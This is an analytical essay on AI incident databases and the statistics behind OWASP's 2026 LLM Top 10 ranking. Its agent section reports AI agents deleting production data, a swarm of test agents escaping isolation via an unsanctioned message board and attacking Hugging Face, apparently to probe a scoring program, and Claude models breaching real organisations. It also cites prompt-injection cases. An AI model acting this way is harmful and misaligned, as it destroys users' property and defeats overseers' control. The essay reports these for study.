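Between February and April, Atherton similarly searched Balkan news sources and fact-checking services for missed cases, and nine of the 22 scams from that period took place in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. Many used the face of a local doctor or celebrity to sell a medical product. These nine inflate the share of scams in that quarter, but they also suggest that scams are badly underreported, because nobody has searched most of the world's local news in the same way.

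### How many cases involve an LLM application?

At least 22 of the 27 scams from May to July involved a fake image, voice or video. In one case, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask its owners for a vet's fee. In another, a mother near San Francisco received a fake kidnapping call in her daughter's voice. A company that builds LLM applications could guard against all ten risks on the OWASP list without preventing either crime, because the scammers weren't attacking an application.

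Language models are most prominent in three of the table's groups: errors in formal records, AI agents and cyberattacks, and chatbots. These groups contain 72 of the 257 incidents, or 28%, which is only a rough estimate of the share that involves LLM applications. The formal-records group includes an incident that may not have involved a language model, in which a system skipped and mispronounced graduates' names at a ceremony in Arizona. The count also leaves out two cases in the political group in which chatbots misjudged authentic images or video from the war in Iran.

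Errors in formal records are the largest group, with 29 of those 72 incidents. Most fit OWASP's misinformation entry. The cases include lawyers' invented citations, a KPMG report with allegedly fabricated references, and two South African government documents, including the draft national AI policy, that cited works which don't exist. Most of these documents are public, which probably inflates the group's share.

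Two of the 23 incidents in the agent and cyberattack group closely match prompt injection. In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly sent a Morse code message that led a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The same month, somebody hid instructions in a Brazilian labour-court petition to try to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. The second case resembles the white-text email to the refund assistant, although the database records only an attempt.

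Most of the 20 chatbot cases don't fit any OWASP entry well. In at least three, people reportedly consulted ChatGPT while planning an attack on others. These users meant harm, and the application gave them what they asked for. In other cases, chatbots allegedly reinforced a user's delusions or encouraged suicide.

The reports often don't identify the software. Cybernews found ChatGPT named in 35 of its 346 cases, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. Together, these four were named in at most 68 cases, or 20%. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. When a scam circulates on Facebook, journalists can name Facebook, but they rarely learn which tool made the video or whether a chatbot wrote the messages. The 28% may therefore understate how often language models contribute to harm, even if few of the missing cases involve a flaw in an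 application.

Developers can see some misuse that journalists miss, because they have records of how people use their models. For example, Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant. It also said that three Chinese AI companies had used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities on a large scale. Google alleged that a group had used its Gemini model to build phishing sites for text-message scams.

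Such disclosures give good evidence about methods, but each developer sees only its own users. A gang might write its messages with one company's chatbot and clone voices with another company's tool, and neither company would see the whole fraud. If the gang runs a free model on its own computers, no developer sees how it is used. Adding the companies' totals wouldn't give a full picture, because they look for different kinds of misuse and choose which cases to publish.

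### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger than the AI Incident Database, with about 19,349 incidents and hazards in late November 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards earlier that year. About 37% of those entries were hazards, which are events that could have led to harm but hadn't.

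The first 16 entries the monitor displayed for 24 November 2026 were eight incidents and eight hazards. The hazards include a protest in London against advanced AI, a Greek company's plan for a defence subsidiary, and New York's ban on chatbot toys. Six of the eight incidents involve fake documents, people or news, including bank transfers that a man in Naples forged with AI to avoid paying fines. That fits the pattern in the AI Incident Database, although one day's news is a tiny sample.

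Language models write and label these entries, and they sometimes make mistakes. In the entry about employees of AI companies who warned of uncontrollable models, the explanation for the label is about a different story, a proposed global speed limit on AI development.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applied stricter checks to the monitor's entries, screening each one for actual harm and for whether an AI system had contributed. It also merged entries that duplicated incidents in the AI Incident Database or in AIAAIC, the collection of AI incidents and controversies that Lambros and Wilson used. By September 2026, this left 6,129 incidents from the monitor alone, a third fewer than the OECD's own total from months earlier. Some of that difference comes from merging duplicates rather than excluding harmless events.

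The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together contributed another 2,872, for a total of 9,001. The OECD supplied 68% of them, so any ranking based on the combined set would mostly reflect its news feed. The imbalance can be even greater for particular harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which children suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of these (86%), AIAAIC 141, and the AI Incident Database 47, or fewer than one in 25.

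AIAAIC also accepts events that only potentially cause harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). AIAAIC's advantage is that people do more of the classification. *AI Harmonics* (2025) used it instead of the OECD's monitor to study severity, partly because experts rather than language models had recorded who was affected.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 clusters, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each cluster's share of coverage over time. These shares measure media attention, so the share for privacy could fall even as privacy breaches become more common, if journalists write even more about deepfakes.

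The total number of reports has the same weakness. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, after averaging more than 300 in recent months. The OECD notes that AI incidents have nevertheless fallen as a share of all AI news, but neither figure measures the risk of using AI.

### Frequent harms and severe harms

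These databases count each incident once, however many people it affects. One entry from mid-2026 covers more than 8,000 users whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned by mistake over harmless images. Another covers one man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a scammer who imitated a relative's voice. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was at one point generating 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate it would have produced about 160,000 in a day, far more than all the incidents in the databases combined.

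Financial losses vary just as much. At least five of the scam records added between May and July 2026 give the amount a single victim lost, from about $2,000 in Indore to nearly $1 million for a pensioner in Ontario. The Ontario loss exceeds the other four combined, and leaving it out would cut the average by well over half, so the average would be almost useless to a bank for predicting the next loss.

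Deaths are even harder to compare with money. The chatbot group makes up only 8% of the 257 incidents from February to July, but it includes allegations that chatbots contributed to the deaths of at least four users. It is hard to establish what role a conversation played in a suicide. OpenAI, for example, has rejected the claim that ChatGPT encouraged 16-year-old Adam Raine to kill himself in 2025. But if even some of the allegations are true, this small group may well have caused more harm than the much larger group of scams.

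According to the AI Incident Database, MIT's domains sort types of risk and have no category for physical injury or financial loss, so the MIT researchers' tracker also rates how much harm each incident caused. In the June 2026 test, two people rated ten kinds of harm for each of ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close answers. With this much disagreement, a ranking of AI harms by severity will depend heavily on who did the rating. A language model can match the two raters' agreed answers more closely, but those answers may still be wrong.

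Rare but severe harms may also be missing from the record because they haven't happened yet. Suppose the refund assistant loses $400 a week to fraud, or $20,800 a year. The retailer also runs an agent that has a one in 200 chance each year of destroying its order records, which would cost $5 million. On average, the second risk costs $25,000 a year, more than the fraud. But there is a 95% chance that ten years will pass without such an accident, in which case the retailer's incident log for that decade would contain only the refund fraud.

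### Agents that reached real systems

Several companies have already had accidents of this kind. Atherton noticed a rise in agent failures in early 2026 and described these cases, most of which rest on the victims' own accounts:

- Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reportedly deleted the production database, servers and backup snapshots of the online course provider DataTalks.Club.
- An agent in the code editor Cursor reportedly deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS while it worked on a test version of the system.
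- Google's Antigravity reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive when it tried to clear a project's temporary files.
- Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while it tidied a desktop.
- Amazon's coding tool Kiro reportedly played a part in a 13-hour outage of a cost-tracking service in mainland China.

Nobody attacked these agents. They had permission to use the systems but did something their users hadn't wanted, which makes the cases good examples of excessive agency. The PocketOS agent had what OWASP calls excessive permissions, because work on a test system doesn't require permission to delete the real one.

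In other cases, agents got into systems they had no permission to enter. An agent from the security company CodeWall reportedly gained unauthorised access to the database behind Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. The most serious cases came to light in July 2026, too late for Atherton's roundup. Atherton mentions that several notable agent cases from the end of that month were processed after the roundup's cutoff.

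Between 11 and 13 July, somebody attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible, and described the events in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its own account that month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

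Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model published a malicious software package on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 systems.

These cases prove that agents can break into real companies without anyone telling them to attack those targets. They don't show how often this happens, for several reasons. The first is that incidents can be counted in different ways. The Hugging Face case could count as one attack, one victim or about 700 misbehaving agents. Anthropic's disclosure covers three organisations, but 15 incidents if we count only the systems that ran the package.

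Chance also matters when the numbers are so small. Suppose an analyst counts three independent break-ins during some period. If break-ins occur at random, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 per period (the 95% confidence interval), a 14-fold range. The uncertainty is even greater for 700 agents that joined a single attack, because they influenced each other and shared the same faulty isolation, which makes them much closer to one observation than to 700.

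Calculating a rate also requires the number of test runs in which nothing went wrong, and the tests differ from ordinary use. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, whereas a refund assistant would not need to scan other companies' servers. Dividing the number of break-ins by all conversations with these companies' models would give a tiny rate that would not measure the risk in either tests or ordinary use.

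Outsiders usually can't calculate a better rate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect detailed records of their own systems' failures, while public databases depend on news articles and voluntary reports. An AI company could publish the number of agent runs in each type of test, how many left the permitted environment, and what damage followed. It would also have to say how carefully it searched its logs.

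## How did OWASP's authors estimate frequencies from incident records?

In their study for the 2026 OWASP list, Lambros and Wilson wanted to find out which of the 20 candidate risks occur most often. They collected public records, had language models sort them by risk, measured how often the models were wrong, and corrected the totals for those errors. They had no count of the conversations or agent runs that went well, so the study can't show how likely an application is to fail.

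This method is more careful than counting labels, but for records of actual harm it relies on an assumption that can multiply a count by about 100.

### The records

The collection held 7,714 records from four databases. Three of these list software flaws: CVE, GitHub Security Advisories, and OSV, which the Open Source Security Foundation runs. The fourth, AIAAIC, covers AI harms and controversies. Of the 7,714 records, 1,075 lacked a usable label, which left 6,639 for the analysis.

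About 95% of the 6,639 records are disclosed vulnerabilities, and only 342 come from AIAAIC. If a researcher finds that a framework runs model output as code, and the developers fix it before anyone attacks, that counts as one incident, just as a family losing its savings to a cloned voice does. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) still calls all 6,639 records real incidents.

The same flaw also often has an entry in each of the three vulnerability databases. Lambros and Wilson don't mention merging these entries. If they left the duplicates in, a flaw in a popular package could count three times, while most harms would count once.

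### Sorting and checking

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each classified a record from its text, using one of the 20 categories or "out of scope". The record was probably clear if all three agreed and ambiguous if each gave a different category.

To measure the errors, Lambros and Wilson compared the models' labels with a human reviewer's final labels for 1,200 records. He had labelled each record before seeing the models' votes, so that they wouldn't influence him.

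The votes must have influenced him anyway. His first answer matched the models' consensus on about 300 records and his final answer matched it on 647, so he must have switched to the models' answer on at least about 350. Many of those changes may have been correct, because seeing other answers can help with a confusing advisory. But the final labels became the answer key for judging the models, so the models were scored partly against their own answers.

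Precision is the share of a category's labels that are correct. It varied greatly between categories:

| Category | Precision |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 93% |
| Supply chain | 93% |
| Attacks through images, video or sound | 44% |
| Fine-tuning that removes safety training | 33% |
| Hidden context exposure | 31% |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 13% |

About seven in eight records labelled as vector weaknesses belonged in another category. The 33% figure for fine-tuning is very unreliable because it is based on a single record.

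In addition to the 1,200 records, the precision estimates use 323 separate checks, all on vulnerability records. Lambros and Wilson report no measured precision for the harm records and assume that about half of those labels are correct. This is odd because they measured recall on harm records for four categories, so the reviewer must have labelled some harm records by hand. Those labels could have given at least a rough estimate of precision.

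### From labels to cases

Recall is the share of a category's true cases that the classifier finds. Together with precision, it allows a simple correction. The number of correct labels equals all the labels times precision, and it also equals the true number of cases times recall. Therefore:

true cases ≈ labels × precision / recall

The next table applies this to two categories. The precisions are the lowest and highest that Lambros and Wilson measured, and the other numbers are invented.

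| | Vector weaknesses | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 100 | 60 |
| Precision | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Correct labels | 13 | about 56 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimated true cases | 26 | about 140 |

The category with fewer labels has more than five times as many cases. A ranking by raw labels would have put vector weaknesses first, mostly because of records that belong in other categories. Many of the 87 wrongly labeled records probably belong under data and model poisoning, where they count as missed cases and lower that category's recall.

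In the formula, low precision reduces an estimate and low recall raises it. Lambros and Wilson get the effect of precision backwards when they write that low-precision entries "get large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. If most of the labels in a category are wrong, the category has fewer true cases than labels, unless its recall is even lower than its precision. They also describe the correction for these entries as larger than the count itself, but a downward correction that large would make the estimate negative.

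OWASP's authors may have explained a correct model badly. They print no equation, so readers can't tell from the text, but someone could check the published code. The difference would be large, since multiplying 100 labels by a precision of 0.13 gives 13 cases and dividing by it gives 769.

If the model does contain this mistake, it couldn't have affected the published rank of vector weaknesses, because OWASP ranked them by the practitioners' vote alone. The mistake would matter more for hidden context exposure, because the incident data counted toward its rank. Its precision is 31%, so dividing by precision instead of multiplying would inflate its count about tenfold.

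### How the model handles uncertainty

The formula treats precision and recall as known, but both are estimated from samples. About 38% of the 1,200 records belonged to none of the 20 categories, which left around 740 for measuring recall, an average of 37 per category and far fewer for rare ones.

If the sample contained only ten true prompt injections and the classifier found four, its recall would probably be around 40%, but anything from 20% to 65% would be plausible. The 60 labels in the example could then represent 86 to 280 cases.

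To deal with this, Lambros and Wilson used Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model begins with a prior, a range of values that seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. It then updates this range with the data to produce the posterior.

In the fine-tuning category, for example, the reviewer checked one label. The prior treated every precision from 0% to 100% as equally likely, with an average of 50%. The published figures imply that the label was wrong, because one wrong label lowers the average to exactly a third, while one correct label would have raised it to two thirds. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the true precision is between 3% and 78% (the posterior's 90% credible interval). Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that the estimate provides almost no information about the category.

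The counts are uncertain too, even if every label is correct. If events happen independently and average 100 a year, a simple model called the Poisson distribution puts about two thirds of years between 90 and 110. Counts of vulnerability records tend to vary more than this because the records arrive in clumps. One researcher who examines a framework closely might file 30 reports in a week, and a new bounty might attract many more.

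The study therefore uses a negative-binomial distribution, which allows for clumps with an extra number, k:

variance = mean + mean² / k

The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is the square root of the variance. For an average of 100, it is 10 under the Poisson model but about 51 under the negative-binomial model if k is 4. With a spread of 51, a category with 130 records might not be more common than one with 100. The method's full name is a negative-binomial measurement-error model, where "measurement error" refers to the corrections for precision and recall.

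A computer then drew 16,000 combinations of plausible values for all these quantities. Each draw gave every category a frequency, and sorting the frequencies gave one possible ranking. Suppose a third category has 40 labels, half of them correct, and its recall could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Its 20 correct labels could then represent anywhere from 200 cases down to 40, so it ranks above prompt injection, with 140 cases, in some draws and below it in others. A category's middle rank across all the draws is its estimate, and the range that contains 90% of its ranks is its credible interval.

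This method is much better than publishing a single ranking with no measure of its uncertainty. But the intervals reflect only the sources of uncertainty included in the model, so events missing from the databases don't widen them.

### The ranking

Lambros and Wilson chart all 20 categories and state a rank or an interval in the text for six of them. The last three in the next table are candidates that OWASP left off the published list. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to tools.

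| Category | Middle rank out of 20 | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 2 | 1–5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Near the top | About 1–6 |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 4–18 |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 8 | 3–15 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 16 | 6–20 |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 16 | 6–20 |

Three other categories are near the bottom: two candidates that OWASP held back and one that it folded into an existing entry. Most of the 20 categories have intervals that cover ten or more ranks.

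An interval of 6 to 20 does little more than rule out the top five. Prompt injection's interval also covers 15 ranks, and a 90% interval would cover about 18 if the data contained no information about a category. Prompt injection is therefore unlikely to be among the three most common categories, but the records don't show whether it ranks fifth or fifteenth.

Twelfth place has nevertheless become the best-known result. Lambros repeats it without its interval in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). In the same post, he warns that another of the study's figures would look more precise than it is without its interval.

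The frequency estimates for data and model poisoning, vector weaknesses, and unbounded consumption are even less certain than their intervals indicate. Nearly all the records for each of these entries come from just one source, either the vulnerability databases or AIAAIC, so the model can't be used to compare the two. Lambros and Wilson call the entries "frame-blind", and OWASP ranked all three by the vote alone.

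Lambros and Wilson's description of weaponized LLM abuse doesn't fit the data. They say the category's 863 records are mostly disinformation, synthetic media and deepfakes. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 records to the whole study, so at least 521 of the 863 come from vulnerability databases, whose advisories rarely describe deepfakes. Either the models put many ordinary flaws in this category, or its contents are quite different from what Lambros and Wilson describe.

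### The 1% assumption

For 16 of the 20 categories, the study has no measurement of the classifier's recall on harm records, so the model assumes a recall of about 1%, with a range around it. Someone who started with no opinion would reach this estimate after seeing the classifier miss all of 100 true cases, but the study reports no such test.

The low-recall assumption makes the estimates much larger, although Lambros and Wilson call it conservative. If a category has ten harm records and half the labels are correct, the five correct labels imply about 500 incidents at 1% recall. The prior also allows recall as low as 0.05%, which would imply about 9,800 incidents, or as high as 2.9%, which would imply about 170. If they had given recall a prior like the one they used for precision, which averages 50%, the same ten records would imply about ten incidents.

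The estimate of 500 true cases also exceeds the number of harm records in Lambros and Wilson's collection, which is 342. They define recall as the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and they measure it on records in that collection. Five correct labels would therefore mean a recall of at least about 1.5%, even if all 342 harm records belonged to the same category. A recall of 1% could make sense if it included events that never reached AIAAIC, but nobody can measure that by checking records that did.

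A few news stories could therefore change the ranking. For example, category X might have 200 vulnerability labels and no harm records, while category Y has 20 vulnerability labels and ten harm records. If 90% of the vulnerability labels are correct and the classifier finds 60% of the true cases, X has about 300 cases and Y has 30. But Y's harm records include five correctly labelled stories, which add another 500 cases at the assumed recall. If the model adds the two groups together, Y has about 530 cases and ranks above X.

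Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP describes misinformation as one of the top threats by incident occurrence. That description rests on this analysis, so it matters whether misinformation is one of the 16 categories.

Lambros and Wilson don't name the 16, and the evidence is mixed on whether misinformation is one of them. They attribute its high rank to many deepfake and disinformation stories from AIAAIC. With so many harm records, misinformation is more likely than most categories to have had enough in the reviewer's sample to measure recall. They also warn that precision on misinformation's harm records is unmeasured, but they don't give the same warning about recall.

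On the other hand, misinformation ranks surprisingly high for a category that supposedly draws on at most 342 stories, given that weaponized abuse has 863 labels and ranks only eighth. The assumed 1% recall could explain this, as could a large number of vulnerability records wrongly labelled as misinformation. Misinformation's narrow interval could reflect good measurement, but it could also result from a count so inflated that the category ranked near the top in almost every draw.

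Suppose 100 harm records carry the misinformation label and half of those labels are correct. The estimate then depends almost entirely on recall:

| Recall | Estimated misinformation cases |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 63 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 1% | 5,000 |

At 80%, these records could hardly explain why misinformation ranks second, but at 1% they would put it near the top whatever else the databases contained. Precision is also in doubt, because Lambros and Wilson found that their classifier puts too many records into misinformation, sensitive information disclosure, and attacks through images, video or sound. If only a quarter of misinformation's harm labels were correct, instead of the assumed half, each estimate in the table would halve.

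Even if misinformation isn't one of the 16, the assumption still affects its rank, because it inflates the estimated frequencies of some competing categories. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about how common misinformation is until someone tests a different assumption. Anyone with the published files could easily do this by setting the recall to 10% or 50% and running the model again.

### Would another classifier change the order?

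Lambros and Wilson had four other models relabel the evaluation records, because a ranking that depended on one classifier's labels would be of little use. They fixed the rules for declaring a winner in advance, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

To win, a model had to beat the original classifier on balanced accuracy, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, and pass a significance test. The original scored 0.863, and none of the four alternatives beat it. The original classifier's ranking of the categories has a correlation of 0.918 with the human reviewer's (1 would mean an identical order). The last column shows how much each alternative raised or lowered that correlation, where the text reports it.

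| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Change in rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.863 | – |
| Llama 405B | 0.744 | +0.001 (−0.047 to +0.055) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.733 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | – |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.691 | −0.012 (−0.053 to +0.028) |
| Several models combined | – | +0.009 (−0.032 to +0.050) |

Every reported interval includes zero, so none of the alternatives produced a clearly better or worse order. The original has more of an advantage on balanced accuracy, but that measure gives little weight to the kind of error that distorts a count. Lambros and Wilson say guessing would score about 0.5. This suggests they asked a yes-or-no question for each category, because guessing among 20 categories would score only about 0.05.

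Suppose ten of the 1,200 records are vector weaknesses, and a classifier finds eight of them but also mislabels 54 other records as vector weaknesses. It finds 80% of the true cases and correctly rejects 95% of the rest, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.88. But its precision is only 13%, and its total of 62 cases is about six times the true number.

A rank correlation of 0.918 across 20 categories corresponds to a typical error of about two places in a category's rank. The correlation rose to 0.971 when Lambros and Wilson adjusted the sample to match the mix of categories in the full collection.

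Lambros and Wilson call the reviewer's labels "held-out truth", which normally means data that wasn't used to build the method, but they also used the same 1,200 records to measure the error rates for the correction. Correcting labels with error rates measured on the same records always gives the right totals, because the formula reverses the errors. For the corrected totals, they therefore used cross-validation, measuring error rates on one part of the data and testing them on another. Under cross-validation, the original and combined models were about equally accurate.

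The four alternatives are also a weak test because three of them, Llama 405B, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3, seem to be the same models that originally sorted the records. The fourth, Mistral Large, dates from 2024. Although all four are described as frontier models, none is newer than 2025, so the result doesn't show what the best models of August 2026 would have done.

Lambros and Wilson also leave it unclear what the original classifier was, because they describe it in two incompatible ways. They first describe it as a vote among the three models, with "out of scope" as one of the options. In the relabelling test, however, it puts every record into one of the 20 categories, including the 38% that belong in none.

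The confusion matters because precision measured on one classifier can't correct another's counts. If the published counts came from the version that never chose "out of scope", it must have forced many unrelated records into the 20 categories. At least one of the alternatives did better, recognising 49% of the out-of-scope records when the original recognised none. Lambros and Wilson accept that their recall correction can't repair this error, but argue that it inflates some totals without changing the order.

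The experts voted without using any of the classifiers, so relabelling the incident records couldn't have changed their ranking. OWASP's authors nevertheless conclude that the ranking is robust because neither the four models' labels nor the reviewer's changed it. The relabelling only shows that a few older models put the incident categories in roughly the same order. It doesn't show whether that order matches what happens to users of LLM applications, and none of the reported tests varies the 1% assumption.

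### A check on other incidents

The method matched about 12 labels (26%) on another OWASP group's 46 AI agent incidents. Random guessing among 20 categories would match about 5%, so the method did better than chance.

Lambros and Wilson call this modest corroboration, but it seems closer to a warning that the method may not work well on agent failures, which are becoming more common in the harm databases. With only 46 incidents, the true match rate could plausibly be between 16% and 40%, and even 40% would be poor.

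### Who checked the work

Lambros and Wilson lead the OWASP list, so they had an interest in finding that the evidence supported the list. The author who labelled the 1,200 records also reviewed the labelling rules and the statistical analysis. Lambros and Wilson disclose all of this. They describe the study as exploratory, say that it isn't peer-reviewed or an official OWASP document, and call for independent reviewers.

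OWASP's authors run a list based mainly on experts' votes, yet they report that the incident record agrees only weakly with the experts. Their interest in the list doesn't seem to have made them hide unfavorable results, though it shows more in their interpretation, especially in the claim that the experts' ranking is robust.

They also published the code, the labels, and the reviewer's first and final answers, so outsiders can recalculate most of the figures. A second person could label the same 1,200 records to show how much the answer key depends on one reader. It would be harder to find out which flaws attackers have used, because the published records have internal numbers instead of CVE identifiers and 497 of them have no text, so nobody can simply match them against CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

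## Why do practitioners and the incident record disagree?

OWASP had good reason not to rely on the incident record alone, because the record has weaknesses. It counted for a quarter of the 2026 ranking, and the rest came from a survey in which practitioners scored each of the 20 candidate risks for importance.

### Combining the vote with the record

Lambros and Wilson put each risk's rank in the vote and its estimated incident rate on a common scale, then added them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They did this for each of the model's 16,000 draws, which gave every risk a range of possible positions. A simpler version that uses each risk's rank by incident rate, instead of the rate itself, gives nearly the same order and can be worked out by hand. The next table applies the weights to the two ranks of the five risks on which the vote and the incident record differ most.

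| Candidate | Rank in the vote (interval) | Rank in the record | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 | 3.75 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 | 7 |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 | 9.25 |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 | 10.25 |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 | 14.75 |

On these figures, misinformation would overtake prompt injection only if the vote's weight were below about 45%. The vote's actual weight of 75% is a judgment. According to Help Net Security, the project leads defend it by saying that one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn what practitioners think.

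The risks in the second and third rows score higher than misinformation, but neither is on the published list. OWASP used the blend to order the ten existing entries, not to choose them, so they are not necessarily the ten highest-scoring risks of the 20. Memory poisoning could reasonably be left to the agentic list, which already covers it.

The table also leaves out the four narrower risks that OWASP folded into existing entries, but the real blend counts their incidents towards those entries. Prompt injection therefore gains the incidents labelled as attacks through images, video or sound, a label the classifier applies to too many records. As a result, the incident record probably lowered prompt injection's ranking less than its twelfth place suggests.

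### Twenty-nine voters and hundreds of contributors

About 29 people answered the OWASP survey that produced the expert ranking. The hundreds of AI security experts credited in OWASP's announcement are everyone who contributed to the edition. News reports have confused the two groups. Help Net Security, for example, says that hundreds of practitioners voted on every earlier list and then that "the vote" still carried 75% of the weight in 2026, which makes the 2026 vote sound just as large.

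Each respondent accounts for roughly 2.6% of the final ranking, so ten of them carry about as much weight as all 6,639 records. Twenty-nine is also a small sample. If the 29 were a random selection of practitioners and 17 of them rated one risk above another, the share of all practitioners who agreed could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. But the selection wasn't random, because people who answer an OWASP survey already take an interest in the list.

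### How weak is the agreement?

Lambros and Wilson measured agreement between the two rankings with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The result is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true figure could be anywhere from slight disagreement to moderate agreement. The interval is wide partly because only 17 of the 20 candidates have usable incident ranks, and partly because most of those ranks are very uncertain.

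The disagreements are uncertain too. The model gives a probability of more than 83% that the vote and the record place each of the five candidates in the table above in different thirds of the ranking. Even two unrelated rankings would place a given risk in different thirds about 67% of the time, so 83% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds. The disagreement is clearest for misinformation, at 99%.

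The votes and the incident record can also differ when both are right, because voters judged importance while the incident model estimates frequency. In the refund assistant's hypothetical year, a voter could reasonably consider fraud more important than wrong answers because it cost the most, even though wrong answers happened 25 times as often.

Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, also says that the vote and the incident data measure different things. He describes the vote as what practitioners worry about and the incident data as what has caused real-world harm. This overstates what the incident data show, because they consist mostly of disclosed flaws.

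### Three tiers

The published list has ten places, but the model supports only three groups.

| Tier | Entries | How often they rank near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Leading pair | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure | Top three in 99% and 95% of draws |
| Middle | Excessive agency; supply chain; data and model poisoning | Ranges overlap |
| Tail | Unbounded consumption | Top five in about a third of draws |
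| Tail | Misinformation; hidden context exposure; vector and embedding weaknesses; insecure output handling | Top five in fewer than one draw in 20 |

Even the top-ranked risk depends on the method: prompt injection comes first in the full blend, but sensitive information disclosure comes first in the simpler version that uses only ranks. The percentages also depend on giving 29 practitioners' opinions a 75% weight. The 99% figure means that prompt injection almost always scores near the top under that weighting, not that it is 99% certain to be one of the three biggest risks.

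Insecure output handling fell from fifth to tenth as five entries overtook it. Excessive agency and unbounded consumption rank above it in most draws, so the evidence supports a fall out of the top five. The model can't separate it from the other three (misinformation, hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses), so a different draw could easily have put it seventh.

The entry's wider scope may not have raised its rank. One of the risks merged into it, apparently insecure code written by AI assistants, ranks near the bottom in both the vote and the incident record.

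The practitioner vote alone decided where unbounded consumption, data and model poisoning, and vector weaknesses ranked on the new list. Practitioners, not the incident record, therefore raised unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, as Help Net Security correctly reports. ReversingLabs gives the common account that the 75/25 balance decided every place, which is wrong for these three entries.

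Practitioners have good reasons to worry about cost. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can lead to dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated attempts at a step that keeps failing. An attacker can exploit this, but an agent stuck in a loop can also exhaust a budget by itself. None of this shows how many companies have received a ruinous bill.

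The incident record also seems to have little influence on the rest of the list. OWASP's leads say its quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when voters and records differ sharply, but it didn't do so in the two cases with the largest gaps. The record counted against prompt injection, which stayed in the top tier, and in favour of misinformation, which stayed in the tail. Misinformation did rise from ninth to seventh, but the order within the tail isn't reliable.

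### Why is prompt injection low in the record?

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP says prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten if incidents alone decided the ranking. By incidents, prompt injection ranks twelfth of 20 candidates, but its plausible range covers 15 places, seven of them in the top ten. Some of the gap between voters and incident records may therefore be noise.

OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to block prompt injection, which means fewer successful attacks reach public databases and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, but the count depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed, and how many of the successful ones are recorded as prompt injection. Very different situations can produce the same count, as these invented numbers show.

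| | Strong defences | Few attacks | Poor records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share recorded as prompt injection | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Records | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the defence effect is the main cause, companies' logs should contain many blocked attacks, and applications with weak defences should suffer far more than others. Lambros and Wilson cite no counts of either. Their data are also poorly suited to detecting the effect, because most of the records are disclosed flaws. Researchers can report a flaw that nobody has attacked, so blocking attacks does little to reduce the number of disclosures, although better defences could leave researchers with fewer working exploits to report.

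Some of what OWASP's supporters say about prompt injection fits badly with the defence effect. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, more attacks should be getting through. Invicti accepts the defence effect but also calls injection through images, audio and video mostly undefended, in which case defences can't explain a shortage of incidents of that kind.

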